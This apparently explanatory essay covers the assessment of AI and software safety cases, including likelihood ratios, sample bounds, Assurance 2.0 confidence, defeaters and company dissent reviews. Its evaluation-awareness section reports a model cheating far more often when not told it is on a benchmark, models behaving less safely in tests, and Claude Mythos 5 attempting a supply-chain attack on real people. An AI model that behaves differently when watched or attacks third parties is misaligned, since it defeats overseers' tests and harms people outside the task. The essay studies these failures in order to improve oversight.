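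METR gave Anthropic two versions of the review on 27 April 2026. One covers the report as it stood. The other leaves out two issues because it assumes that Anthropic would disclose the missing answer and restore the word "modest". These corrections would make the report describe the survey accurately, but they would not improve the survey itself. For future surveys, METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option such as "less than 1%". Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but did not, and it redacted nothing. METR wants to remove this veto from later reviews.

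Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) updates the threshold for the automation of AI research and introduces new arrangements for reviewing such reports. In its September system card, the company cites external testing by METR as consistent with its own assessment, so that assessment no longer depends on Anthropic's evidence alone.

The February survey does not support claims about the newer models. METR notes that even the original claim did not extend to Claude Mythos Preview, which is more capable than Opus 4.6. By November the debate had shifted to whether AI might speed up research without replacing researchers. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) disputed Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for automated research. He cited a METR estimate, published days earlier, that AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic by a factor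 of about 1.9. Asking whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher would not have revealed that speedup.

### Models that recognise the test

If a model can tell it is being tested, it may behave differently than it would in use, and the claim is usually about its behaviour in use. This evaluation awareness is a small concern for the hospital's summariser, because the pharmacists tested it on real letters with the clinics' settings. It is a much larger problem for tests of whether a model would sabotage work or break rules, because these generally use invented situations.

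Anthropic reported evaluation awareness in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examined each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. The 43% scored 6 or more, meaning the internal signs of awareness connected to a concrete choice the model made. The shares for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36%, 35% and 32%. Reading internal states is useful because the awareness does not always appear in the text a model writes, as Anthropic acknowledged in the system card for Mythos 5.

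A checker cannot tell from these percentages how far to adjust a test result. A model might notice every test and behave the same regardless, or notice one in ten and cheat in the other nine. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) makes this criticism of the Mythos 5.2 system card, which gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

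Two experiments from November 2026 measured the effect directly and appear to disagree. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used a single task for this comparison, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, a checker who saw only the 7% figure would badly underestimate how often Fable 5.2 cheats when the prompt doesn't mention a benchmark.

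Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the other direction. At OpenAI, they studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six of their models behaved safely less often in tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the test or an incorrect one moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

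This may partly explain the result for Fable 5.2, because peralice's extra line both announced the benchmark and named what it measured. If so, the checker should care more about what the model thought the test was for than about whether it suspected a test. This is only a plausible reading, however, because the two experiments used different models and tasks.

A checker can ask for results from the same test with and without such a cue, and for results from real use where they exist. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) place a model in the role of research assistant at an AI laboratory to see whether it sabotages safety research. They separately examine whether the model can tell such scenarios from real deployment and whether it tends to do so. Developers can also make the test more realistic. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating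 deployment*, OpenAI takes real conversations with identifying details removed and simulates how a new model would behave in them. This works only for uses that resemble past ones, and a new product may not have any past uses.

A checker should treat good results differently from bad ones. UK AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. It called the finding encouraging but would not conclude that the models never would. Every model it tested could reliably tell its test scenarios from deployment data when prompted. A checker should accept such a result with that limit stated.

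In July 2026, during one of the institute's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people who had no part in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A developer who dismisses a failed test because "the model knew it was a test" is relying on a belief that may be mistaken.

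### Models as reviewers

A frontier model can produce more transcripts in a night than a team can read in a month, so the team may want another model to check them. Ordinary software can already match fingerprints and recount responses. Judging whether a test suits a claim is harder, and there is little evidence that models can do it.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model scores when it prefers the one that experienced researchers preferred. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Guessing would score 50%, and with so few pairs each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so even the best score is hard to distinguish from guessing. Claude Opus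 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents.

A reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that neither side had a fair chance. The reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 reasoned in very little text and could not search the web. More effort might raise both scores.

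A larger difficulty in applying TASTE to artifact review is that it tests whether a model can tell which of two research ideas is better, while a checker has to decide whether a finished report supports a particular sentence. A model could be poor at comparing ideas and still be good at checking reports. SoundnessBench (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, using 1,099 real research proposals to test whether models can judge if a method is sound. But proposals are still plans, so they contain no failed runs or miscounted answers to find.

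TASTE reports that estimated agreement between human reviewers was 53% before discussion. After they discussed their differences in pairs, it rose to 68%, counting only judgments they felt strongly about. Some of the disagreements had arisen because one reviewer misread the proposal. Two checkers who work separately and then compare notes would catch mistakes of that kind.

Developers are already using models as reviewers, before there is better evidence of how well they do it. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes Claude's review of the main risk assessment, which is hardly independent because the assessment concerns Claude models. A team that wants a model to check its reports could first test it on old reports with planted errors, such as a wrong version number or a blank answer recorded as a "no", and count how many it finds.

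## Weighing how strongly evidence supports a claim

If the checker accepts the pharmacists' report, the hospital knows that version 4.2 passed a test. It must still judge how much the pass should raise its confidence that summaries omit a recorded allergy in fewer than 1 letter in 1,000. The pass is strong evidence if a system that breaks this limit would probably have failed. However carefully the pharmacists worked, the result is weak evidence if almost any system would have passed.

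### The likelihood ratio

Let C be the claim and E the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false:

likelihood ratio = P(E|C) / P(E|not C)

By Bayes' theorem, the team can multiply its prior odds on the claim by this ratio to get its odds after seeing the evidence. Odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1, and 0.9 means 9 to 1.

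Suppose a system that meets the claim passes the hospital's test with probability 0.9, and one that does not meet it passes with probability 0.1. The ratio of these probabilities is 9, so a team that began at even odds ends at 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9. Suppose instead that the test letters had leaked into the model's training data. A system that does not meet the claim might then have memorised the right answers, and its chance of passing rises to 0.6. The ratio drops to 1.5 and the team ends at a probability of only 0.6, although the pharmacists' report would look the same in both cases. Evaluation awareness can weaken a test in the same way, if a system that does not meet the claim behaves better when it recognises the test.

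The result also depends on how probable the team thought the claim was before seeing the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) give a standard medical example in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*. A test detects every case of a disease but also flags 10% of healthy people, and 1% of the population has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 9% chance of being ill, yet people who try the puzzle guess 85% on average. The positive result is fairly strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 10, and Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that people report this strength when they mean to report a probability.

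Philosophers and statisticians have proposed several confirmation measures, which express how much a piece of evidence supports a claim, as distinct from how probable the claim is after the evidence is considered. I. J. Good and Alan Turing used one of them, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, while breaking codes in the Second World War. The table applies three measures to the hospital's test, starting from even odds and using base-10 logarithms.

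| Measure | What it compares | No leak | Leaked letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Logarithm of the likelihood ratio | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| Keynes | Logarithm of the probability after the evidence divided by the probability before | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Eells | Probability after minus probability before | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The measures can rank evidence differently, but they usually agree when the evidence is strong. Bloomfield and Rushby do not insist on numbers and leave the threshold to the assessors. They value the questions behind the measures, because anyone who uses Good's measure has to think about how a bad system would have performed.

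A claim can have a high probability after a weak test if it was already likely to be true. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) work through an example with invented numbers in which software that passes its tests is 99.49% likely to be correct, but was already about 98.5% likely to be correct before testing. Incorrect software would pass 33% of the time because the test oracle, the means of deciding whether each output is right, is poor, so the likelihood ratio is only about 3. When they add a check on whether the specification is testable, incorrect software passes 13% of the time and the ratio rises to about 7.5. The hospital's oracle is its two pharmacists, and testing them on summaries with planted omissions would help to show how reliable they are.

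### What a clean sample can support

The hospital does not have to guess how often a bad system would pass, because it can count letters. If the true omission rate is p and the letters are independent, the probability of finding no omissions in n letters is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n

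If the rate were above this bound, a clean sample would turn up less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below it. That is different from a 95% probability that the claim is true, which would also depend on the prior odds.

If the pharmacists read 3,000 letters and find no omissions, the bound is 0.998 in 1,000, which is just low enough to support the hospital's claim. If they find one omission, the bound rises to about 1.6 in 1,000, which is too high to support it. The claim may still be true, since one omission in 3,000 is well under the limit, but the team would need about 4,750 letters with only one omission to show it. The pharmacists actually read 4,000 letters and found no omissions, which gives a bound of 0.75 in 1,000. A single omission would have raised that to about 1.2.

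Good systems also often fail this kind of test. A system that omits an allergy in 1 letter in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of writing 3,000 letters without an omission.

The letters are probably not independent, however. A clinic may use one template for all its letters, and if the software misses the allergy box on that template, it will miss it repeatedly. Suppose the letters come in groups of 10, one group per sender, and the correlation between failures within a group is 0.2. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

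design effect = 1 + (group size − 1) × correlation = 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8

Dividing by 2.8 reduces 3,000 letters to an effective sample of about 1,070, with a bound of 2.8 in 1,000. The pharmacists' 4,000 letters become about 1,430, and their bound rises to 2.1 in 1,000, more than twice the limit. To meet the limit, the team would need 8,400 letters of this kind with no failures. The adjustment is approximate for rare failures, and a sample with no failures can't show how failures cluster. The team therefore has to estimate the correlation from earlier versions or similar systems, or take fewer letters from each sender.

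For a claim of one in a million, the same formula requires about three million independent trials with no failures. If the pharmacists spent a minute on each letter, they would need 50,000 hours. Testing against the threshold of 10⁻⁷ per year in Buhl and colleagues' sketch would take about 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe, which is why the sketch relies on an inability argument instead.

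### Tests that share a flaw

Passing two independent tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 9, would raise the hospital's odds that the system is good from even to 81 to 1, a probability of almost 0.99. But suppose the same two pharmacists grade both tests, and both tend to overlook allergies that appear only in a letter's footer. A system that drops footers could pass the first test and would then very likely pass the second. If a failing system that has passed once passes again with probability 0.8, and a good one with probability 0.9, the second pass has a likelihood ratio of only 1.125. It raises the probability that the system is good from 0.90 to 0.91.

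The second test should therefore be one that a bad system would probably fail even after passing the first. The hospital could use different graders and letters from different senders. Five benchmarks provide much less evidence than five independent tests would if they have all leaked into a model's training data, or if the same unreliable model grades them all.

Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report describes how to combine diverse evidence. Suppose testing alone makes engineers 95% confident that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, alone makes them 90% confident. If the two methods fail independently, the engineers can multiply their remaining doubts, 5% and 10%, to get 0.5%, so they are 99.5% confident. Independence matters most when each piece of evidence is weak. Two pieces that each give 49% confidence would together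 give 74% if independent, but otherwise could give anything from 49% to 98%, depending on how much they overlap.

Bloomfield and Rushby then suppose that the engineers are only 90% confident that the two methods are diverse enough. They multiply 99.5% by 90% to get 89.5%, and conclude that diversity adds little when people doubt it. But 89.5% is lower than the 95% from testing alone. Even if static analysis caught nothing that testing had missed, the engineers would still have the test results, so their confidence should not fall below 95%. Bloomfield and Rushby's own formula gives 95% for complete overlap.

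### Confidence in a whole case

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and assessing complete assurance cases. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they assess confidence from four perspectives: logical soundness, probability, challenges to the argument, and residual risks. They want justification to be "indefeasible", meaning that no remaining credible doubt could change the decision.

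The argument must first be sound. Wherever possible, the sub-claims in each step must guarantee the claim above them, and writers add side-claims to close any gap. For example, the hospital's assumption about its pharmacists would become a side-claim with its own support. Evidence can never guarantee a claim, so assessors use confirmation measures, or the reasoning behind them, to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to treat the claim as true.

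Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference between a measurement and an inference with a problem about aircraft armour. During the Second World War, American analysts counted bullet holes in returning planes and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage but only 1.11 in the engine. These counts did not justify the inference that the fuselage most needed armour, because they covered only planes that survived, and planes with badly damaged engines had not come back. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended armouring the areas with fewer holes, such as the engine.

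Bloomfield and Rushby calculate a probability for a case only when it is sound. In 2022 they proposed two methods. One multiplies the confidence in all the sub-claims and side-claims, and the other adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1. Both give much lower probabilities for large arguments. If every claim rests on three sub-claims and a side-claim, and the team is 99% confident in each item at the bottom, the product is 96% one level up, then 85%, 52% and 7% at the next three levels.

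By December 2025 they no longer recommended either calculation for general use, and they now choose a formula based on how the sub-claims relate. The table shows their results for three sub-claims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.

| Relation between the sub-claims | Calculation | Confidence in the claim above |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, and nobody knows how they depend on each other | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 0.55 |
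| All must hold, and they are independent | Product | 0.61 |
| Each builds on the one before | Product, with 0.89 and 0.95 for the later steps given the earlier ones | 0.76 |
| Each covers a separate part of the risk | Average, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.87 |
| Each supports the whole claim, with complete overlap | Highest of the three | 0.90 |
| Each supports the whole claim, with independent doubts | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

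The new approach is more sensible because a backup should add confidence and a further necessary step should reduce it. But the answer then depends heavily on how assessors judge the argument's structure. Assessors who agree on all three starting figures could still report anything from 0.55 to 0.997.

Finally, the team must remove or reduce any residual doubt whose risk (its likelihood combined with its worst consequences) is above the agreed threshold. Minor doubts are individually below the threshold but can together exceed it. For example, a team might tolerate ten unresolved warnings from a static analysis tool but not a hundred. Negligible doubts stay below the threshold even in large numbers. Somebody has to justify classifying a doubt as minor or negligible, because the logical assessment then ignores it.

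### The case against a single number

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016; journal version 2017), written for NASA, reviewed twelve methods and found little evidence that any of them gives trustworthy results. Most proposers had only shown that their method gave a plausible answer for one example. One team had compared its results with the judgments of 31 master's students, who might have been wrong. Another had asked 21 safety experts whether its method would make assessments more accurate, and 13 said it would.

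Graydon and Holloway then altered the proposers' examples and got implausible results from nine of the twelve methods. They had no suitable example to alter for the other three. One of their arguments covered 21 hazards, and the evidence about one hazard was strongly unfavourable. The method still gave the system a score of 0.765 out of 1 for sufficiency, because good evidence about the other hazards outweighed the bad. When they merged 19 of the hazards into one, without changing the system, the score fell to 0.079. With another method, they cut confidence that the hazard list was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%, and confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%.

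They also warn that people may trust a number more than a verbal judgment based on the same knowledge. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this happens, noting that before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates even though engineers had serious concerns about the shuttle's O-ring seals in the cold. But words can mislead too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people had different ideas of what a "fair chance" of success meant. In *Certus*, Diemert and Weber (2025) propose a compromise in which assessors use vague but meaningful terms and software combines them as fuzzy sets, which have gradual boundaries.

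Bloomfield and Rushby reply mainly that the older methods used probability where they should have used logic. Under Assurance 2.0, an argument with one badly supported hazard would be unsound, so nobody would calculate a probability for it. Their formula also responds properly to an incomplete hazard list. If confidence that the list is complete fell from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence in safety would fall from 89.9% to below 0.1%.

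This reply answers the counterexamples but not the larger objection. Graydon and Holloway suggested three ways to test a method: whether different people get similar figures from the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system get similar figures, and whether systems with lower figures have more accidents. Avoiding known counterexamples does not show that a method would pass any of these tests. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves recommend probability as a supplement, mainly for comparing arguments and deciding where to spend effort.

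### Numbers in a frontier AI case

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied the earlier version of Assurance 2.0 to part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim was that a developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days. It had three sub-claims: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within five more, and the developer shuts the system down within another day. The paper assigned these illustrative probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, and four side-claims probabilities between 0.7 and 0.9. Multiplying all seven gives a confidence of 0.17. Adding up the doubts instead, where each doubt is one minus the probability, gives a confidence of zero. To be 95% confident in the claim, a team would have to be about 99.3% confident in each of the seven.

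Bloomfield and Rushby returned to this example in 2025. They had given up the product as a general method, but they concluded that it was exactly right here because each step depends on the one before. They got 0.22 after leaving out one side-claim. The figure is therefore low because of the plan and the assumed probabilities, and a better formula would not raise it. A developer would have to improve the monitoring or the shutdown procedure, or add a safeguard that works when they fail.

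The calculation can still help a team decide which doubt to resolve first. Barrett and colleagues estimated that resolving a doubt about the monitoring would raise the result from 0.17 to 0.25, while resolving one about the shutdown would raise it only to 0.20. The inputs are again invented, but a team could vary them to see whether the monitoring doubt still comes first.

Getting credible inputs is harder. Barrett and colleagues tried a panel of 50 simulated experts run on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The experts gave probabilities, saw a summary of one another's answers and revised their own for up to five rounds. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events actually happened. The team then used the panel to estimate the probabilities of doubts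 in the cyber case. It gave a 67% probability that developers have incentives against shutting a system down, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points over ten runs.

Such consistency is weak evidence of accuracy. Graydon and Holloway point out that a method that always reports medium confidence is perfectly repeatable. The 50 experts also share one model's training, so they may share its mistakes. Success at forecasting public events may not carry over to predicting how one company behaves under commercial pressure. Barrett and colleagues also cite interviews with 19 human safety practitioners, of whom 13 had negative views of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

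### Starting from a partial belief

Numerical estimates are easier to defend when they come from counted trials and a limited judgment about the system. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that assessors can combine subjective confidence with a record of failure-free operation to get a worst-case estimate of reliability. Conservative Bayesian inference does this without requiring assessors to assign a probability to every possible failure rate.

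Suppose the hospital's team thinks, from the supplier's record with similar software, that there is a 50% chance the omission rate is 1 in 10,000 or lower, and has no view about the other 50%. The method is to assume the least favourable case, with the first half of the probability at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the second just above the limit of 1 in 1,000, where a failing system has the best chance of passing. The probability of a clean sample of 4,000 independent letters is then 0.67 at the lower rate and 0.018 at the higher one. The likelihood ratio is about 37, so a clean sample leaves the team at least 97% confident that the software meets the claim. A sceptical colleague who started at 20% would end at 90%.

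These figures make conservative assumptions about the missing beliefs but not about the sample. If the letters come in groups of 10 with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the effective sample is 1,430 and the team's 97% falls to 78%. Taking two letters from each sender instead of ten would reduce the design effect to 1.2 and raise the figure to about 95%.

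## Challenging the case from inside the organisation

The people who calculated how confident the hospital could be also chose the sample and ran the test, and they want to introduce the software, so they are badly placed to notice what they have overlooked. The hospital therefore asks a nurse at the eye clinic, who had no part in the work, to look for reasons the case might be wrong.

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) calls sceptical debate the best defence against confirmation bias, people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe. It recommends recording the debate in the case as a set of defeaters.

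### What a defeater can attack

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) calls a defeater rebutting if it denies a claim, undermining if it attacks the evidence for the claim, and undercutting if it attacks the inference from that evidence to the claim. The nurse finds one defeater of each type.

Her rebutting defeater comes from a small trial in which she ran the software on 800 letters that record an allergy. Three of the summaries left out the allergy. If the true omission rate were 1 in 1,000, three or more omissions in 800 independent letters would occur about 5% of the time, so she has good reason to doubt the top claim.

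Her undermining defeater is that both pharmacists may have overlooked allergies printed in a letter's footer. If so, their report shows only that they noticed no omissions.

In her undercutting defeater, she accepts that the pharmacists counted correctly but points out that their letters came in groups of ten from the same senders. Allowing for that raises the upper bound on the omission rate to 2.1 in 1,000. The claim therefore does not follow from the report, even though both may be true.

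A team that confuses these types can waste a lot of work. Having the same pharmacists read another 4,000 letters from new senders would help with the grouping problem but not with the footers, which they might skip again.

### From doubt to decision

In Assurance 2.0, the nurse draws each defeater as a red oval that points to the part of the diagram she questions. She can start with something as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". Until somebody investigates, the drawing software treats that part of the argument and every claim that depends on it as unsupported, so a single open doubt keeps the whole case unfinished.

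Whoever investigates the doubt builds a small argument for or against it beneath the oval. If the doubt is mistaken, the team keeps it as a comment so that the next person with the same worry can find the answer. If the doubt is right, the team has to change the case or the system, or accept the flaw as a residual doubt.

The three omissions the nurse found were all in summaries of letters from one practice, whose template puts allergies in a side box. The team answers this defeater by narrowing the claim to exclude letters on that template. This alone would not protect patients, so the hospital also stops the software from summarising those letters, and doctors read them in full.

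New evidence removes the undercutting defeater. The pharmacists read 4,000 fresh letters, at most two from each sender, and find no omissions. The bound falls to 0.9 in 1,000, just under the limit.

The doubt about footers is harder to remove. The nurse plants 50 omissions of footer allergies in a pile of summaries, and the pharmacists catch 48. That is reassuring, but the bound goes back over the limit if their true catch rate is below 90%, and pharmacists with a true rate of exactly 90% would still catch 48 or more about one time in nine. The medical director accepts the remaining doubt under her own name because clinic doctors also ask patients about allergies before they prescribe. She asks the team to repeat the check with more planted omissions within six months.

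The software's supplier might want to contest the nurse's findings, and Assurance 2.0 allows a defeater to attack another defeater. But the reply has to address a particular step in her reasoning. The supplier could usefully reply that she tested version 4.1, if that were true, but replying that the software does not omit allergies would only repeat the original claim.

Bloomfield and colleagues designed their software to assume that each step of an argument is sound until somebody attaches a defeater. They prefer this to having reviewers tick a box, because a defeater records the reason for a doubt. But a step nobody has examined looks the same on the diagram as one that a careful reviewer examined and accepted. A diagram without defeaters is therefore reassuring only if the team also records who looked for them and how.

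Such records are often poor. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) describes current practice as ad hoc and proposes a standard card, based on 46 papers and the researchers' own experience of building safety cases. Its 16 criteria include how the defeater was found, the finder's expertise, the version and component affected, the severity, the risk that remains after the response and what should prompt the team to reconsider the defeater. The card also keeps rejected arguments, which can help an auditor judge how seriously the team took a challenge. Gohar and colleagues applied the card to two systems but have not yet run user studies, so it is unclear whether a busy team would fill it in properly.

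Teams that don't have time to resolve every doubt must also decide which to address first. Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking defeaters by their effect on confidence in the top claim, their effect on the argument's logic, their likelihood of being correct and the effort needed to resolve them.

### Arguing by elimination

Some engineers use eliminative argumentation, which builds the whole case around doubts. The hospital would start with its top claim and list every reason it might be false: the software might miss allergies in tables, it might confuse an allergy with a side effect, or the pharmacists might have missed some omissions. The team would produce evidence against each reason, then ask what might be wrong with that evidence, and continue until it reached points that need no further argument.

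Listing the reasons a claim might be false forces people to imagine failures, which a purely positive argument does not. But ruling out every reason on the list establishes the claim only if the list is complete, and the team may have missed an important one.

Supporters sometimes measure progress with a Baconian probability, which is a pair of counts. A team that has resolved eight of nine defeaters writes 8|9. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that confidence should rise as the team resolves more defeaters, but that the method does not define by how much. The ninth defeater could be trivial or fatal. A lazy team that thinks of only three defeaters and resolves them all can write 3|3, so managers should not use these figures to compare teams.

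Goal Structuring Notation has a dialectic extension for the same kind of debate, which adds a relationship for challenges. The nurse could build a counter-argument from the usual goals and solutions and connect it to the element or link she disputes. If her challenge succeeds, the team marks that element as defeated. The case can then keep its supporting argument while showing where people disagree.

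### Language models as challengers

A language model can produce many more doubts about an assurance case than a member of staff may think of in an afternoon. In 2024 Viger and colleagues gave GPT-4 fragments of two industrial assurance cases and asked it for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the case. One case was for a car's adaptive cruise control and the other was for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own beam. The model generated 75 defeaters for the car and 97 for the collider. One was that the collider's case relied entirely on a single monitoring system to detect dangerous beam losses.

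*Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) compares the scores two reviewers gave each defeater. They scored from 0 to 2 on what was wrong, where in the case it was and why it mattered, with 2 meaning specific and reasonable. On the "why" part of the cruise control defeaters, the reviewers gave the same score 56% of the time, when chance alone would produce 57%. Their totals imply that about half of the 75 defeaters got the top score from both reviewers. About as many would have if each reviewer had given out the same number of top scores at random, so these ratings are little help in picking out the good defeaters.

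Agreement was better on other parts. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44 across the two systems.

Rohlinger and colleagues then trained software to rate defeaters automatically and report an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect. That average overstates the software's accuracy. They tested it on defeaters that the reviewers had disagreed about and, judging by the scores, counted a rating as correct if it matched either reviewer. The same classifier scored between 0.43 and 0.69 when compared with one reviewer at a time. It also gave the top score to the "why" part of 40 of the 42 cruise control defeaters in the test, so a team could not use it to filter out many bad ones.

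Other early experiments, including *CoDefeater* (2024), had some success in getting models to find defeaters. In late 2025, *LLMs as Judges* extended the work from generating doubts to reviewing whole cases in GSN, a task it describes as not previously automated. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current models would probably write better defeaters. As of 2026, researchers still lack a reliable way to tell good defeaters from bad ones, and evidence that the generated doubts lead teams to make safer systems.

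The models may also be finding hazards and failure conditions in the system rather than flaws in the argument. Rohlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Graydon that draws this distinction. "The monitor might fail" is a hazard, and engineers already have established methods for finding hazards. A general search for defeaters may not replace those methods.

### OpenAI's dissent reports and vetoes

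AI companies have begun to assign particular people to challenge the case. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published initial guidelines for training its most capable models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any such training run continues.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. Once the training team has finished its safety case, someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, which includes a separate assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run.

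Internal oversight bodies, such as the Safety and Security Committee, can read the safety case, and auditors should get enough access to check whether it is valid. The leaders responsible for a training run answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

The required reply prevents the training team from ignoring the dissenter. However, the team could reply to every objection without resolving the most serious one, and a senior reviewer would then have to veto the run or allow it to continue. Each reviewer has a veto, so one worried reviewer can stop a run even if the others are satisfied. The vetoes add less protection against a flaw that the dissenter missed, because all the reviewers read the same case and the same report.

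Tying leaders' performance reviews to safety cases could give them a reason to fix problems early, but leaders whose bonuses depend on a clean record may also hope for a mild dissent report.

According to Bu, OpenAI was still putting many of the recommendations into practice internally in September and expected to revise them over the following weeks. The company described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and rules for halting training. It also required one review before a model moved from research to use by staff and another before release. It is less clear whether every frontier training run now gets a dissent report, and OpenAI does not appear to have published one.

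### Anthropic's internal reviewers

Anthropic had already tried an internal challenge and published the results. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would take harmful actions on its own initiative and contribute to a catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger reviewed the report for the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team, and METR reviewed it from outside.

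According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the project, the internal reviewers checked the report's facts and had access to the same information as the people who wrote it. They saw the passages that Anthropic (2025) redacted from the public version. They took part in several rounds of revision before writing their review, so they could influence the report as well as criticise it.

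Like METR, they endorsed the report's assessment of the risk but doubted some of its argument and evidence. Both teams had seen evidence that the report did not include, so their agreement does not show that the published evidence is sufficient. The same applies to METR's agreement in its later review of the staff survey.

Bowman and colleagues substantially revised their threat models (accounts of how a model might cause harm). The work also supported changes to how Anthropic trains its models, intended to make the models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. Bowman and colleagues credit these changes to the drafting process and both review teams, so we cannot tell how much the internal reviewers achieved alone.

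The team that wrote the report did not accept every concern, and believed it could have resolved some of the remaining disagreements with more discussion and time. It published anyway and listed some possible improvements in an appendix. Publishing the reviews beside the report lets readers see the disagreement, but this is not the same as accepting each objection as a residual doubt.

The stakes were unusually low because Opus 4 was already in use and Anthropic had determined that the model did not cross the capability threshold at which the company's policy would require such a case. A harsh review might have embarrassed Anthropic, but it would not have delayed a launch. The pilot therefore provides good evidence that internal reviewers can improve a report, but almost none about whether they could stop a release.

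Anthropic's stress-testing team also reviewed the 2026 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR received a draft of that review (METR, 2026), as it had for the pilot (METR, 2025). An outside reviewer who starts from an internal review can save time but may miss the same problems. Barrett and colleagues want outside challengers as well as internal ones, and outsiders can even write a complete counter-case.

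### What challengers need

Challengers need time to work before the decision is made, while their findings can still change it. Anthropic's reviewers ran out of time to settle their disagreements, even though no launch depended on their review. At OpenAI, the dissenter starts when the safety case is complete, and by then the training team may be waiting to begin. The hospital could avoid this problem by giving the nurse the draft claims before the pharmacists start reading, and by releasing her from some clinic shifts to study them.

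The defeaters a challenger can find depend on what they have access to. The nurse needed the sampling record to discover that the letters came in groups of ten, because the pharmacists' final report did not show it. For an AI company, the equivalent may be raw transcripts, failed test runs or passages that the public version leaves out.

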